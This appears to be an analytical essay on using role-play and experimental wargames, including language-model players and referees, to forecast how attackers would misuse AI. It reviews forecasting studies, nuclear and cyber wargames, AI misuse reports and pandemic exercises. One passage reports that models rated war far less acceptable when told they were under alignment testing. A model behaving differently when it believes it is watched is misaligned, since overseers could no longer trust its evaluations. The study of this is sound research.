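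If this holds for attackers, analysts would do better to give people roles and let them act against an opponent than to discuss among themselves what a terrorist would do, which is a common kind of exercise.

A role can also change what people are willing to do, even without an opponent. Armstrong ran the drug company case with 83 groups in 12 countries, and none of the simulated boards withdrew the drug. Yet when 71 people answered as themselves, only 2% said they would go on marketing it. In another researcher's version, 39% of people asked to vote as absent board members chose to withdraw the drug, but none of the boards that met did. A group playing an extremist cell may likewise agree on something that each member would have called unthinkable beforehand.

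Role-play can also overestimate how often people take an extreme action. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, 65% of participants gave what they believed were electric shocks up to the maximum level. When a later researcher asked people to act out the experiment, 80% went to the maximum. That was much closer than the 1% psychology students had predicted, but still 15 percentage points too high.

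### How strong is the result?

The number of conflicts is a better measure of Green's sample size than the number of forecasts, and there are only eight conflicts. Green tested the difference between role-players and game theorists as if every forecast were independent, but all forecasts about the same conflict have the same right answer. If something unusual about the nurses' conflict made the answer easy to reach by role-play, it helped all 22 groups.

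Even so, chance alone is unlikely to explain why role-players beat game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of this would be 1 in 256, the same as getting eight heads in a row. Role-play's general accuracy is much less certain. Its scores ranged from 29% to 90%, and if the eight conflicts were a random sample of all conflicts, a 95% confidence interval for the average would run from about 45% to 79%.

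The conflicts were not a random sample. Armstrong warns that researchers may pick past conflicts because the outcome is surprising, which makes expert opinion look worse than it is. Both researchers checked for this by comparing easy conflicts with hard ones, and found that role-play reduced errors by about the same amount in each group. This test is weak because each group had only three or four conflicts, and it can't show whether they resemble the conflicts a government would want to forecast.

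The lists of options also helped the role-players, who knew the options while they played. For six of the eight conflicts, Green or Armstrong wrote the list after the conflict was over, so the right answer was always on it. Every group of forecasters had the same list, so the comparison between methods is still fair, but role-players would probably score lower than 62% if they had to come up with the decision themselves. For three conflicts, though, most of the five people Green asked to rate the options thought that none fully matched what had happened.

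Several game theorists who declined to take part told Green that their subject is about how players should act rather than how real people will. Green later acknowledged that there was no sign that the participants had built formal models, so the study tested game theorists but not necessarily game theory. According to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog summary of the debate, a commentator named Bolton argued that designing a role-play requires game theory. This is partly right, since someone must decide who the parties are and what they can do, but it doesn't explain why students with the same information did better by acting out the roles than by thinking about the situation.

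Armstrong was also closely involved in the work he assessed. His earlier studies supplied four of the six original conflicts and 119 of the 158 role-play forecasts. By his own account, he expected reviewers to reject Green's paper, so he got the editor's permission to promise publication if Green responded reasonably to their concerns. Armstrong disclosed this himself, and it doesn't make the results wrong, but it makes independent replication more important. In *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) called for supporters of game theory to repeat the study. Green and Armstrong produced the follow-ups from 2004 to 2011 themselves, drawing largely on the same conflicts.

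### From pay disputes to attacks

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Armstrong recommended role-play for decisions in the war on terrorism. His evidence came from labour, commercial and civil disputes. In those cases the parties were already in conflict, and everyone knew who they were and roughly what they wanted. An organiser could summarise what mattered in about a page.

Some AI misuse comes close to this. When a criminal group has stolen a hospital's data and demands a ransom, two parties with opposed interests negotiate over a short list of outcomes. A role-play might predict fairly well whether the hospital pays and whether the group accepts less. A confrontation between two governments after a cyberattack is similar, if few others are involved. With many parties, role-play's advantage may disappear. Armstrong found that a university's mock party conventions, in which students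 represented states and interest groups, picked the eventual US presidential nominee in 8 of 12 contests, as often as opinion polls did.

Players cannot reproduce such an exchange for a secret biological plot, because no defender is present. The closest of Green's cases is the drug company, where the other side was also absent. It was the only case in which game theorists beat role-players. Armstrong also invented some details of that case to make its extreme nature obvious. Green's cases therefore give little support for using role-play to forecast what a hidden group would do.

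The organiser of such a game also has to invent the attacker. If the role sheet describes a small group that has a trained biologist and wants to kill as many people as possible, the players may well choose a biological weapon, but mostly because of what the organiser wrote. They would probably choose something else if the sheet described a group that wants publicity for a local grievance, and nobody knows how many real groups fit either description.

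The result can also depend on whether organisers ask players to do what they themselves would do in the role or what they think the real person would do. Armstrong cites research in which this made a substantial difference, and says it is unclear which works better. The two instructions may lead to similar play when the role is a trade union negotiator. But a player asked to be a terrorist must either act as a basically peaceful person in a strange situation or act out an idea of terrorists that may come from films. Armstrong advises running some sessions each way and trusting the results less if they differ, which would be easy to add to any misuse game.

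Role-play can also miss rare choices. Armstrong suggests running about ten sessions and treating the share that end in a given decision as the probability of that decision. Ten sessions are enough to show that a strike is likely, but if 5% of groups would choose a mass-casualty attack, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten would include one. Green's role-players also started in the middle of a dispute, so their decisions don't show how often such disputes begin. In the risk chain, role-play could therefore inform the choice of attack or target but not the number of attempts.

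### Does it matter who plays?

Most of Green's and Armstrong's role-players were students. Armstrong concludes that the choice of role-players is not critical, citing a 1977 review of political role-playing that found similar results with experts and novices. He advises organisers to look for people who resemble the real parties only if doing so is cheap.

Green's own data fit that view, although the numbers are tiny. For the steel company, Green gave some groups a self-described natural leader as chairman and people with quantitative skills in the finance and planning roles. Five of those eight groups reached the real decision, as did five of the nine groups cast at random. For the nurses' strike, two groups consisted of people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators, managers and mediators. They argued for an hour and a half without agreeing, while the students typically took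 an hour or less. When Green asked how the talks would have ended, both experienced groups named the correct outcome.

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer reached a similar conclusion with far more data. *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer, 2022) combines 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens. Kertzer finds that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. However, most of those experiments were not games. Reddie, one of the researchers behind the SIGNAL game, still lists how elite and non-elite play compare as an open question in the lecture slides *A (Very) Brief Introduction to (War)Gaming*.

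For misuse, the relevant experts are people who have carried out attacks, and a small study of burglars suggests that this experience matters. Nee, White and colleagues (2015), in *New methods for examining expertise in burglars in natural and simulated environments*, asked former burglars and students to carry out a mock burglary in a real house and in a computer simulation. In both settings, the burglars spent more time than the students in the areas with valuable goods, took a more systematic route, and stole fewer but more valuable items. The simulation seems to have worked, since it showed the same differences between the groups as the real house did, but the students were poor stand-ins for burglars.

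These results are compatible. Students and officials may respond similarly to an offer or a threat because most people have bargained, but choosing what to steal depends on skills that students have had no reason to learn. A misuse game involves both kinds of decision. Ordinary players may give a fair idea of whether a group would back down under pressure, but be much worse at predicting which target an experienced ransomware gang would pick or when it would bother to use a chatbot. Researchers could recruit former fraudsters and hackers to play attackers, but there are hardly any former biological terrorists to recruit.

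### What Aum Shinrikyo did

Analysts can also forecast an attacker's decisions from past cases. In Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, experts who compared a conflict with similar past ones in a structured way were right 45% of the time. Experts without a formal method were right a third of the time, and role-play was more accurate than either. For biological and chemical terrorism, analysts most often turn to the case of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect led by Shoko Asahara.

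Aum had plenty of money, trained scientists and several years in which the police largely left it alone. It tried repeatedly to use biological weapons in the early 1990s, but these attempts caused no known deaths. In June 1994, members released the chemical nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. Their targets were judges hearing a land dispute against the sect. In March 1995, members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The immediate aim was to disrupt a police raid the leaders expected.

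A designer who imagined a rich apocalyptic sect with its own laboratories would probably have predicted the wish to kill on a large scale, but a land dispute would have been a less obvious motive. The designer might also have let the biological attacks succeed, since the group seemed to have everything it needed. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) draws on prison interviews with former senior members and describes a programme that had far more enthusiasm than competence but continued despite its failures. A game that lasts an afternoon is too short to include years of failure or a leader who refuses to give up.

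Both of Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attacks were responses to opponents, first a court and then the police, so a game with a team playing the authorities might have produced something like the decision to strike before a raid. Aum shows that a group can have the intention, the money and the scientists and still fail to make a working biological weapon. But it is a single case, which analysts study because it was so extreme, so we can't infer from it how often other groups would fail. It also doesn't show whether a chatbot would have corrected Aum's mistakes.

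### Who has misused AI, and for what?

There are many more recorded cases of AI misuse, and the people in them mostly wanted money, secrets or influence. Google's threat intelligence group reported in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) that state-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini model, with Iranian groups the heaviest users. The hackers worked faster with Gemini, but Google saw no sign that it had given them new capabilities. OpenAI's June 2025 report on malicious uses described ten operations, including scams, espionage, fake job applications and covert propaganda campaigns, several of which reached hardly anyone.

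Later in 2025 the cases became more serious. In its August threat report, Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from and extort at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. It also described North Koreans who used AI to get and keep remote jobs at large American companies, earning money for their government. Another case involved a ransomware seller who appeared unable to write the ransomware without AI. In November, Anthropic disclosed that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them.

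These last two reports are better evidence of uplift than most, because they describe AI doing work that the attacker could not do alone or would have needed a team for. Neither has a control condition, though, so Anthropic could not see what the attackers would have done without Claude.

The Chinese campaign is also a small test of an official forecast, which it narrowly fits. In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that fully automated advanced cyberattacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. Six months later, Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work in the campaign, with people stepping in at a few decision points.

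The records also include violent individuals. On 1 January 2025, a soldier blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, in an attack where only he died. Police said he had used ChatGPT while planning it. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him information that was already publicly available.

The recorded attackers who misuse AI are mostly people who were already fraudsters, extortionists or spies. Exercises tend to feature a different kind of attacker, such as the fictional extremist group in an exercise by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit organisation. This is reasonable if the purpose is to prepare for the worst case, but participants may come away thinking such groups are typical. A red team free to choose its own aims would be more informative, because organisers could compare the mix of aims with that of recorded attackers.

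### The AI tool that belonged to the victim

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). According to Futurism's November 2026 account of Binance's investigation, the hackers had prepared for months and at one point hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post, in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), that hijacking the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

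North Korea had been stealing cryptocurrency for years, so any reasonable role sheet would have included both the attacker and the aim. But many designs would have missed the role of AI. The usual uplift study varies only the attackers' access to AI, not the defenders' software. Such a study of the Binance theft might have found little or no uplift, because the attackers' own access to AI was not the deciding factor.

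The theft still counts as misuse uplift if the hijacked tool raised the hackers' chance of success or the amount they could steal. Measuring that uplift would require a different control condition, in which the same attackers face a victim with no AI tool. Nobody can run that comparison on the real event, and a group with months to prepare might have found another way in. Players in a wargame could at least have thought of hijacking the tool if the organisers had given the defending company the AI tools that companies now use and let the red team attack anything it liked.

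### The attackers nobody has caught

These records contain only misuse that someone detected and chose to publish. An AI company can monitor its own service, but not a model that an attacker runs on a private computer. The company is also more likely to notice an account that security agencies are already tracking than a newcomer who asks a few careful questions.

Uneven detection can distort a company's records of who misuses its model. Suppose that 900 fraudsters and 100 state hackers misuse a model, and that the company detects 10% of the fraudsters and 40% of the state hackers. Its files will contain 90 fraudsters and 40 state hackers, so state hackers will make up 31% of the misusers on file but only 10% of all misusers. A red team whose choices matched the files would reflect the company's detection methods as much as the attackers' behavior.

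The rarest attackers may not appear in records of misuse. If one misuser in 1,000 wants to cause mass deaths and is as easy to detect as the rest, a collection of 200 cases has an 82% chance of containing none. The chance is probably higher, because someone planning such an attack would probably take more care than a fraudster to avoid detection. So if an imagined attacker is missing from the records, we can't tell from them whether that attacker is unrealistic or just rare.

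Researchers could test this properly for common kinds of misuse. They could disguise documented cases of fraud, extortion and espionage, as Green did with strikes and takeovers, and have role-players make the attacker's next decision without knowing what happened. A second group would guess the decision from the same description, and the researchers would score both groups against the real outcome. Ideally, the players would include some former offenders, and the researchers would write the lists of options before looking at the answers. Even if the players scored well, that would be only a weak reason to trust their choices when they play a group planning a pandemic.

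## Can repeated games isolate the effect of a technology?

Comparing players with real attackers shows how realistic the players' choices are, but not how AI would change them. A single game with a chatbot doesn't show this either. If the red team picks a bolder target than expected, the chatbot may be the reason, or the team may just have had a bold leader. Researchers who study new weapons have the same problem, and some deal with it by running the same game many times, with and without the weapon.

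### From a single game to an experiment

In an experimental wargame, researchers write two versions of a game with the same scenario, roles, goals and rules, but only one includes the new capability. They randomly assign each group of players to one version. They choose an outcome to measure beforehand, such as an attack, and after many games with new groups, they compare how often it occurs in each version.

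Assigning groups by chance spreads bold leaders across both versions, so with enough games they roughly balance out. Keeping the rules the same is harder if a referee decides what happens. Letchford and colleagues point out that researchers cannot exactly recreate the conditions of a game that depended on a referee's judgement, so their own game, SIGNAL, has no referee.

### SIGNAL and the smaller bomb

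SIGNAL was designed to provide evidence on an old argument about low-yield nuclear weapons. Some strategists think these weapons prevent war because a threat to use a small bomb is more believable than a threat to use a large one. Others fear that leaders would be more willing to use a small one. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the historical record can't show which side is right.

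In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) compared 425 online games. Three players competed in each game over five rounds to build cities and bases, collect resources and avoid losing territory. Two of them had nuclear weapons. In 209 games, these were all large bombs that each permanently destroyed six spaces on the map. In the other 216, the two players also had a low-yield bomb that destroyed one space and a weapon that disabled infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse.

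Players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of games in both versions. The odds of nuclear use were 2% higher with the extra weapons, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. Converted into percentage points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 points lower to about 9 points higher. SIGNAL therefore rules out a very large effect within the game, but not a modest one.

Reddie and Goldblum call the result statistically insignificant, but they also sum up the game data by saying that nuclear use "appears more likely" with the extra weapons. In *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories*, a later set of slides from a lab that helped to develop the game, Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta (2023) report no statistically significant difference in nuclear use. (They count 210 games without the extra weapons, one more than the paper.) They suggest that the two nuclear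 powers may have been too evenly matched for the extra weapons to matter, or that having nuclear weapons at all matters more than which kind. The slides summarize the result better, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the extra weapons had no effect.

Reddie and Goldblum also surveyed 208 people on the same question and got a different answer. Respondents read about a rival's new military base, an anonymous cyberattack and a nuclear threat, then advised their country's leader. About 33% of those with only large bombs recommended using a nuclear weapon at some point, compared with about 64% of those who also had the smaller weapons. Reddie and Goldblum describe the second group as about three times as likely to do so, but the share roughly doubled, and a threefold increase is closer to the change in the odds.

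The list of options may explain part of this. Respondents with the extra weapons had more nuclear options, and everyone could recommend as many actions as they liked. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only each person's top recommendation, the shares were about 9% and 15%, and the difference was no longer significant. A misuse exercise that adds "use the chatbot" to a list of possible moves could inflate AI use in the same way.

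Players knew the game would end after five rounds, which distorted the game because nobody could punish what they did in the last one. Leaving out the final round lowers the share of games with nuclear use to about 61% without the extra weapons and 66% with them. In about one in eight of the games without the extra weapons, players first used nuclear weapons in the final round.

### A cyber weapon and 115 teams

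SIGNAL keeps its opponents but gives up realistic discussion, and the International Crisis Wargame makes roughly the opposite trade-off. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran the wargame with 580 players in 115 teams to learn whether cyberattacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons would make nuclear war more likely.

Each team of four to six people plays the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power whose neighbour has stirred up a revolt in a disputed region. The team discusses the crisis and writes a plan, choosing from 16 kinds of action. It then writes a second plan for a scenario in which the neighbour has invaded and is considering a nuclear strike. The neighbour never responds and no referee decides what the plans achieve, so every team faces the same two situations. By Wong and Heath's strict standard, this is planning rather than wargaming.

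Each team plays one of four randomly assigned versions. The team may have an "exploit", a cyberattack that can stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons, a "vulnerability", which lets the neighbour do the same to it, both, or neither.

| Version | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
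| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Only about nine or ten teams used nuclear weapons in the game, but all of them had the exploit. If the exploit made no difference and half the teams had it, the chance of this would be less than 1 in 500. The gap between 21% and 11% is much weaker evidence, because it comes from about six teams against three and could easily be luck. Many scholars had expected the vulnerability to be the dangerous part, because a government that fears losing control of its weapons might fire them first.

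Schneider and colleagues attribute the danger to overconfidence in cyber weapons. However, the handout told teams that the exploit had a high probability of success, so teams that relied on it were partly just believing what the organisers had told them. The researchers made the exploit strong so that, if it had no effect, they could rule out an effect from weaker ones too. The teams without the exploit provide better evidence of overconfidence, because in the second scenario a little over 30% of them planned such an attack anyway. This also weakens the comparison, because part of the control group was acting as if it had the technology.

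The researchers call their game "quasi-experimental". Strictly, a quasi-experiment lacks random assignment, but this game had it, so they are mainly conceding that they had loose control over everything else. They ran the game 12 times over several years. The players included naval officers in Norway and Argentina, Indian and Pakistani experts in Thailand, nuclear specialists at Sandia, and students at MIT and Tufts University. Some teams had their own room, some shared one and some met online. With fewer than 30 teams per version, one version could by chance have had many more naval officers than another.

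The long discussions did seem to help players understand the scenario. In an online run of the game, 97.5% of players answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 73% of people who took a survey version. Researchers can't learn much about how people would respond to a scenario if those people have misread it.

### How many games are enough?

The International Crisis Wargame had 580 players, but its sample size for questions about nuclear use is 115. Each team wrote one plan per scenario, so the unit of observation is the team rather than the player. Likewise, ten games with 60 players give ten observations of how a game ends.

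Statisticians have a formula for how much information a grouped sample contains:

effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of people, m is the number in each group, and ρ (rho) measures how alike members of the same group are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). A joint decision has a ρ of 1, so 580 people in teams of about five give 580 / 5, or about 115 observations. Answers that players give individually after a discussion have a ρ between 0 and 1. If ρ were 0.3, the 580 players would count as about 260 independent observations.

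The SIGNAL paper shows how a larger number of observations can make an estimate look more precise than it is. Reddie and Goldblum analysed nuclear use once by game, with 425 observations, and once by nuclear-armed player, with 850. The estimated effect was identical, but its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, fell from 0.218 to 0.154. Entering every game twice would produce the same drop, so the second analysis contains no more information about nuclear use than the first.

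The number of games that researchers need depends on the size of the change they want to detect. If an outcome occurs in a share p0 of games without the technology and p1 with it, the number of games in each condition is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)²

The figure 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose attackers target a hospital in 10% of games without AI and 25% of games with it. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1875) / 0.0225, which is 97, and more exact methods give about 100 games per condition. Researchers would need about 680 games per condition to detect a rise from 10% to 15%. The International Crisis Wargame had fewer than 30 teams per version, so it could reliably have detected only a difference between two versions of roughly 10% versus 40%.

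Small samples are also weak evidence that something doesn't happen. If nobody chooses a biological weapon in ten independent games, the true rate could still be as high as about 26% (the upper 95% bound), since 0.74¹⁰ is about 5%. None of the teams with only a vulnerability chose nuclear use, but even that result is compatible with a true rate of about 10%.

A study with two conditions and 100 teams of five in each would need 1,000 people, and the International Crisis Wargame took about three hours per player. Few organisers can run a study this large, so many researchers now want to use AI models as players.

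### Language models as players

A language model can play a game in minutes and repeat it without fatigue, but the results are useful as evidence about people only if the model plays as people would.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) used a wargame about a fictional clash between the US and China near Taiwan to compare 48 teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, with teams simulated by three OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for the newer GPT-4o. These counts probably overstate how closely the models matched the experts, because a comparison with only 48 human teams can easily miss a real difference.

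The simulated players also had little individuality. Describing all of them as pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change the teams' actions. When the models wrote out the teams' discussions, the players kept what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". This lack of individuality would be a serious defect in a misuse game, where the attacker's personality and motives are much of what researchers want to vary.

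These models are now old, but newer ones have also chosen differently from people. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six recent models the same briefings and options as groups of business students in four crisis simulations. The models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students about 17% to 33% of the time. The study doesn't show how often a second group of students would have agreed with the first, and groups of people may also agree less with each other as a crisis develops.

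*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) tested models as substitutes for people in repeated social dilemmas, where each player gains by being selfish but everyone does better by cooperating. It found that the models matched people as a group but not as individuals. In a misuse study, researchers who checked only the overall share of attacks could miss that the simulated attackers acted for the wrong reasons or reacted to the wrong events.

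Small changes to a game can matter more than the technology that researchers want to study. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played 21 nuclear crisis games against one another. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three quarters with one. No model gave in or withdrew, even when it was losing badly. Payne argues that such simulations are a powerful tool, but only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

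In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (September 2026), League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, report a game that went very differently. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with a long border dispute. The players set their own goals, described their moves freely and avoided war. They avoided war again after League and Dawson gave Red tactical nuclear weapons, much as SIGNAL gave its players smaller bombs. The players used nuclear weapons only when the designers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson report that players in Payne's games used tactical nuclear weapons 95% of the time.

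League and Dawson suspect that the goals written into a game cause much of the aggression. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, instead blame training text that covers threats and deterrence much more than backing down. League and Dawson admit that a few runs of each version can't settle the question. Their game also differed from Payne's in both its goals and its moves, which Payne's players chose from a list. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model, changing the goals and the list of moves separately, which follows the same logic as SIGNAL. Until someone does this, ruthless behavior by AI attackers in a misuse game may mostly reflect an instruction to win.

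### More runs, same bias

Researchers would learn from more runs what a particular model does in a particular game, but the extra runs wouldn't make that model behave any more like a human. League and Dawson compare this to a butcher with a thumb on the scale, who can weigh the steak a hundred times and get a precise weight that is still wrong.

Suppose that people would attack in 20% of games but a model attacks in 40%. After 100 runs, the estimate is 40%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. After 10,000 runs, the margin falls to 1 point, but the estimate is still 20 points too high. The larger study is more misleading in one respect, because its narrower margin more firmly excludes the correct figure of 20%.

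Adding other models helps only if their biases differ. Their biases may be similar, because developers train models on much of the same text and in similar ways. In Solopova and colleagues' simulations, the models agreed slightly more with one another than with the students. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found that its main effects held across repeated games and different models, but does not claim that they apply directly to real states.

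A model's bias doesn't distort the measured effect of a new technology if the bias is the same with and without it. If a model attacks 20 percentage points too often in both cases, the difference between the two rates is still correct. Lamparth and colleagues' results give this approach some support. The experts' choices changed with China's posture but not with the accuracy of a new weapon or its crew's training, and the same was true of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But GPT-3.5 also responded to the training, so a researcher who relied on it would have reported an effect that the human teams did not show.

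The bias cancels only if the model also gives the technology the right weight, and a single sentence in the prompt can change that weight. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 while varying five facts, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. Half the prompts began with a sentence telling the model that this was a test of its alignment with human values. That sentence lowered the average rating from 21 to 7, and every model's average fell.

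The sentence also changed which fact had the largest effect. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but on only eight with it. For the other 12, civilian victims then had the largest effect. Misuse researchers would want to know how much more willing attackers become when AI improves their chance of success. If they used these models to find out, the answer would depend partly on whether the prompt looked like a safety test, and a prompt about terrorism may well look like one.

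Chupilkin collected 12,800 ratings but calculated the uncertainty of the average effect from 20 models, because ratings by the same model are not independent. Running one model many times provides a lot of evidence about that model but little about others.

### Language models as referees

A model can also decide what happens after each move. According to the US Army War College's publication War Room (2026), a few of the college's seminars used language models to speed up adjudication in the 2026 academic year. Faster adjudication makes a game easier to repeat, but if the model's rulings are inconsistent or biased, the results will be too.

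*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured how much the rulings vary. It used 378 scripted moves from nine games about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Whoever made a move stated its chance of success and listed arguments for and against it. The rulebook turned these into a target number, and a 20-sided die decided the result. Epstein kept every die roll but had AI models act as referee by setting the target number, so any change in the result came from the referee.

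Two of the methods came from traditional wargaming. In "semi-rigid" adjudication, the model started from the rulebook's number and could adjust it. In "free" adjudication, it set its own number. Epstein then had each model judge the same moves again:

| AI referee | Results that changed on a second run, semi-rigid | Results that changed on a second run, free |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
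| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Replacing one model with the other changed only about 3 percentage points more results than running the same model twice, and that figure is uncertain because it comes from nine games. How much freedom the referee had therefore mattered more than which model acted as referee. This helps in planning experiments, because the referee's method is easy to fix in advance.

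The overall success rate can hide these changes. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results, but the number of successful moves rose only from 271 to 279 because most of the reversals cancelled out. Such changes matter more when a conclusion depends on few rulings. One published finding of the original exercise, that a new generation of AI agents would take up its predecessors' work, depended on 15 rulings. Each time Epstein reran a referee, the number of games with this outcome changed. Another finding depended on 190 rulings, and its outcome changed in only one game, in one of the repeat runs.

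The panel's answers gave little indication of which rulings were unreliable. Its members could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. Wide disagreement among them also did not predict whether the panel would overturn the rulebook.

Epstein tested an exercise from the Long Game Project, with which he is affiliated. He had no correct rulings to compare the results with, so the study measures consistency but not accuracy. A referee can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong, for example by letting every AI-assisted attack succeed.

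### The same game with and without AI

*Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) proposes experimental wargames about nuclear crises in which some leaders get advice from an AI system and others do not. A game about misuse could apply this design to attackers. Every red team would get the same role, budget, possible targets and time, and would face defenders with the same instructions. Researchers would randomly assign half the teams a real chatbot and the rest ordinary search tools. They would decide beforehand what to measure, such as whether a team attacks at all and which method it picks.

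The earlier games suggest three precautions. Organisers should keep the end of the game secret, so that players can't save their most reckless move for the last round. They should let teams describe their own moves, because listing extra AI options encourages people to choose them. They should also record what each team does with AI, since teams without a chatbot may use one secretly or write one into their plans, just as many cabinets included a cyberattack they didn't have in theirs.

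The red teams would have to be people, because an AI player already has the knowledge that the control group, which attacks without AI, is supposed to lack. Telling the AI to act like someone who has never used a chatbot would add a guess about how such a person behaves. AI players would still be useful for finding faults in the rules before the human teams play.

Deciding what the AI achieves is harder. In SIGNAL, a card specified how much damage each bomb did, and in the International Crisis Wargame, players read in a handout that the cyberattack would probably work. This was reasonable because the researchers were studying decisions. But if a misuse game had a rule that a chatbot doubles an attack's chance of success, the researchers would be assuming the uplift they meant to measure.

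The same thing can happen less visibly. In the rulebook Epstein used, if a move had more arguments for it than against it, each extra argument could add 5 percentage points to its chance of success, up to 15. A team with a chatbot could produce three more arguments in seconds and win more often with the same plan. Referees who judge freely might also be swayed by polished writing. Organisers could reduce this risk by putting all plans into one format and hiding which teams had AI.

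The rules should use success rates from trials with real tasks where possible. Where no such rates exist, the organisers could run the game under several assumptions, including that the chatbot doesn't raise the chance of success. If teams with this chatbot still attack more often than teams without one, the cause is their confidence in AI rather than any real help. With 100 teams of five per version, a game with three versions (no AI, AI that doesn't help and AI that does) would need about 1,500 people.

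Such a game could show what share of teams would switch from not attacking to attacking if AI raised an attack's chance of success from 2% to 6%. This would be evidence about the number of attempts in the risk chain, at least for people like the players. The 2% and the 6% would still have to come from other research.

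## What did smallpox and pandemic exercises get right and wrong?

Most exercises about biological attacks are far simpler than these experiments. Officials work through a scripted disaster once, with no second version for comparison, and the organisers write up the lessons. Health planners have used this format for decades, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative later used it for AI and biology. COVID-19 gave health planners a rare chance to compare their exercises with a real pandemic.

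### Dark Winter

On 22 and 23 June 2001, about a dozen prominent Americans met at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington to play the National Security Council during a simulated smallpox attack. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, former CIA director James Woolsey played the CIA director, and Governor Frank Keating of Oklahoma played himself. Five working journalists questioned Nunn at a mock press conference, according to the organisers' account, *Dark Winter*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

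Smallpox killed about 30% of the people who caught it, and no treatment existed. The US had stopped routine vaccination in 1972. The disease had since disappeared from nature, so a new outbreak would almost certainly be deliberate.

*Dark Winter* (2001), the exercise script from the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, covers three council meetings in a fictional December 2002. On 9 December the players learned of 20 confirmed cases in Oklahoma City and 30 suspected cases there and in Georgia and Pennsylvania. The country had 12 million doses of vaccine. By 15 December there were 2,000 cases and 300 deaths, and 1.25 million doses remained. By 22 December there were 16,000 cases in 25 states and 1,000 deaths, and the vaccine had run out. The players then saw a projection of 3 million cases and 1 million deaths by early February.

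The designers called these last numbers "highly speculative" in their notes to the slide, but the caveat was not widely repeated. Duffy (2003), in a magazine reconstruction of the exercise, begins by saying that a million Americans were dead within seven weeks, and makes clear only later that this was a worst case the players had asked for.

The organisers of Dark Winter drew five lessons. A biological attack could threaten national security as well as health. Federal, state and local governments were badly organised to deal with one, hospitals and vaccine makers had no spare capacity, and officials would struggle with the media from the start. Containing a contagious disease would raise difficult legal and ethical questions. *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) added that leaders were unfamiliar with biological attacks and with their options for responding.

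Several of these lessons were known before the exercise and written into it. The sociologist Andrew Lakoff recounts in *Unprepared* that biodefence specialists had already identified the main problems, including the vaccine shortage, and that the designers built the exercise to draw attention to them. The players contributed their reactions. When they argued over whether the president could take control of the National Guard from the states, the attorney general said that the Civil War had settled the question. The script had helped prompt this argument by having the governor of Texas close the border with Oklahoma.

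Accounts differ on how much the players could change. O'Toole and colleagues write that the organisers worked the players' decisions into the scenario as far as possible, so that key decisions affected the outcome. Lakoff writes that no decision could have averted disaster.

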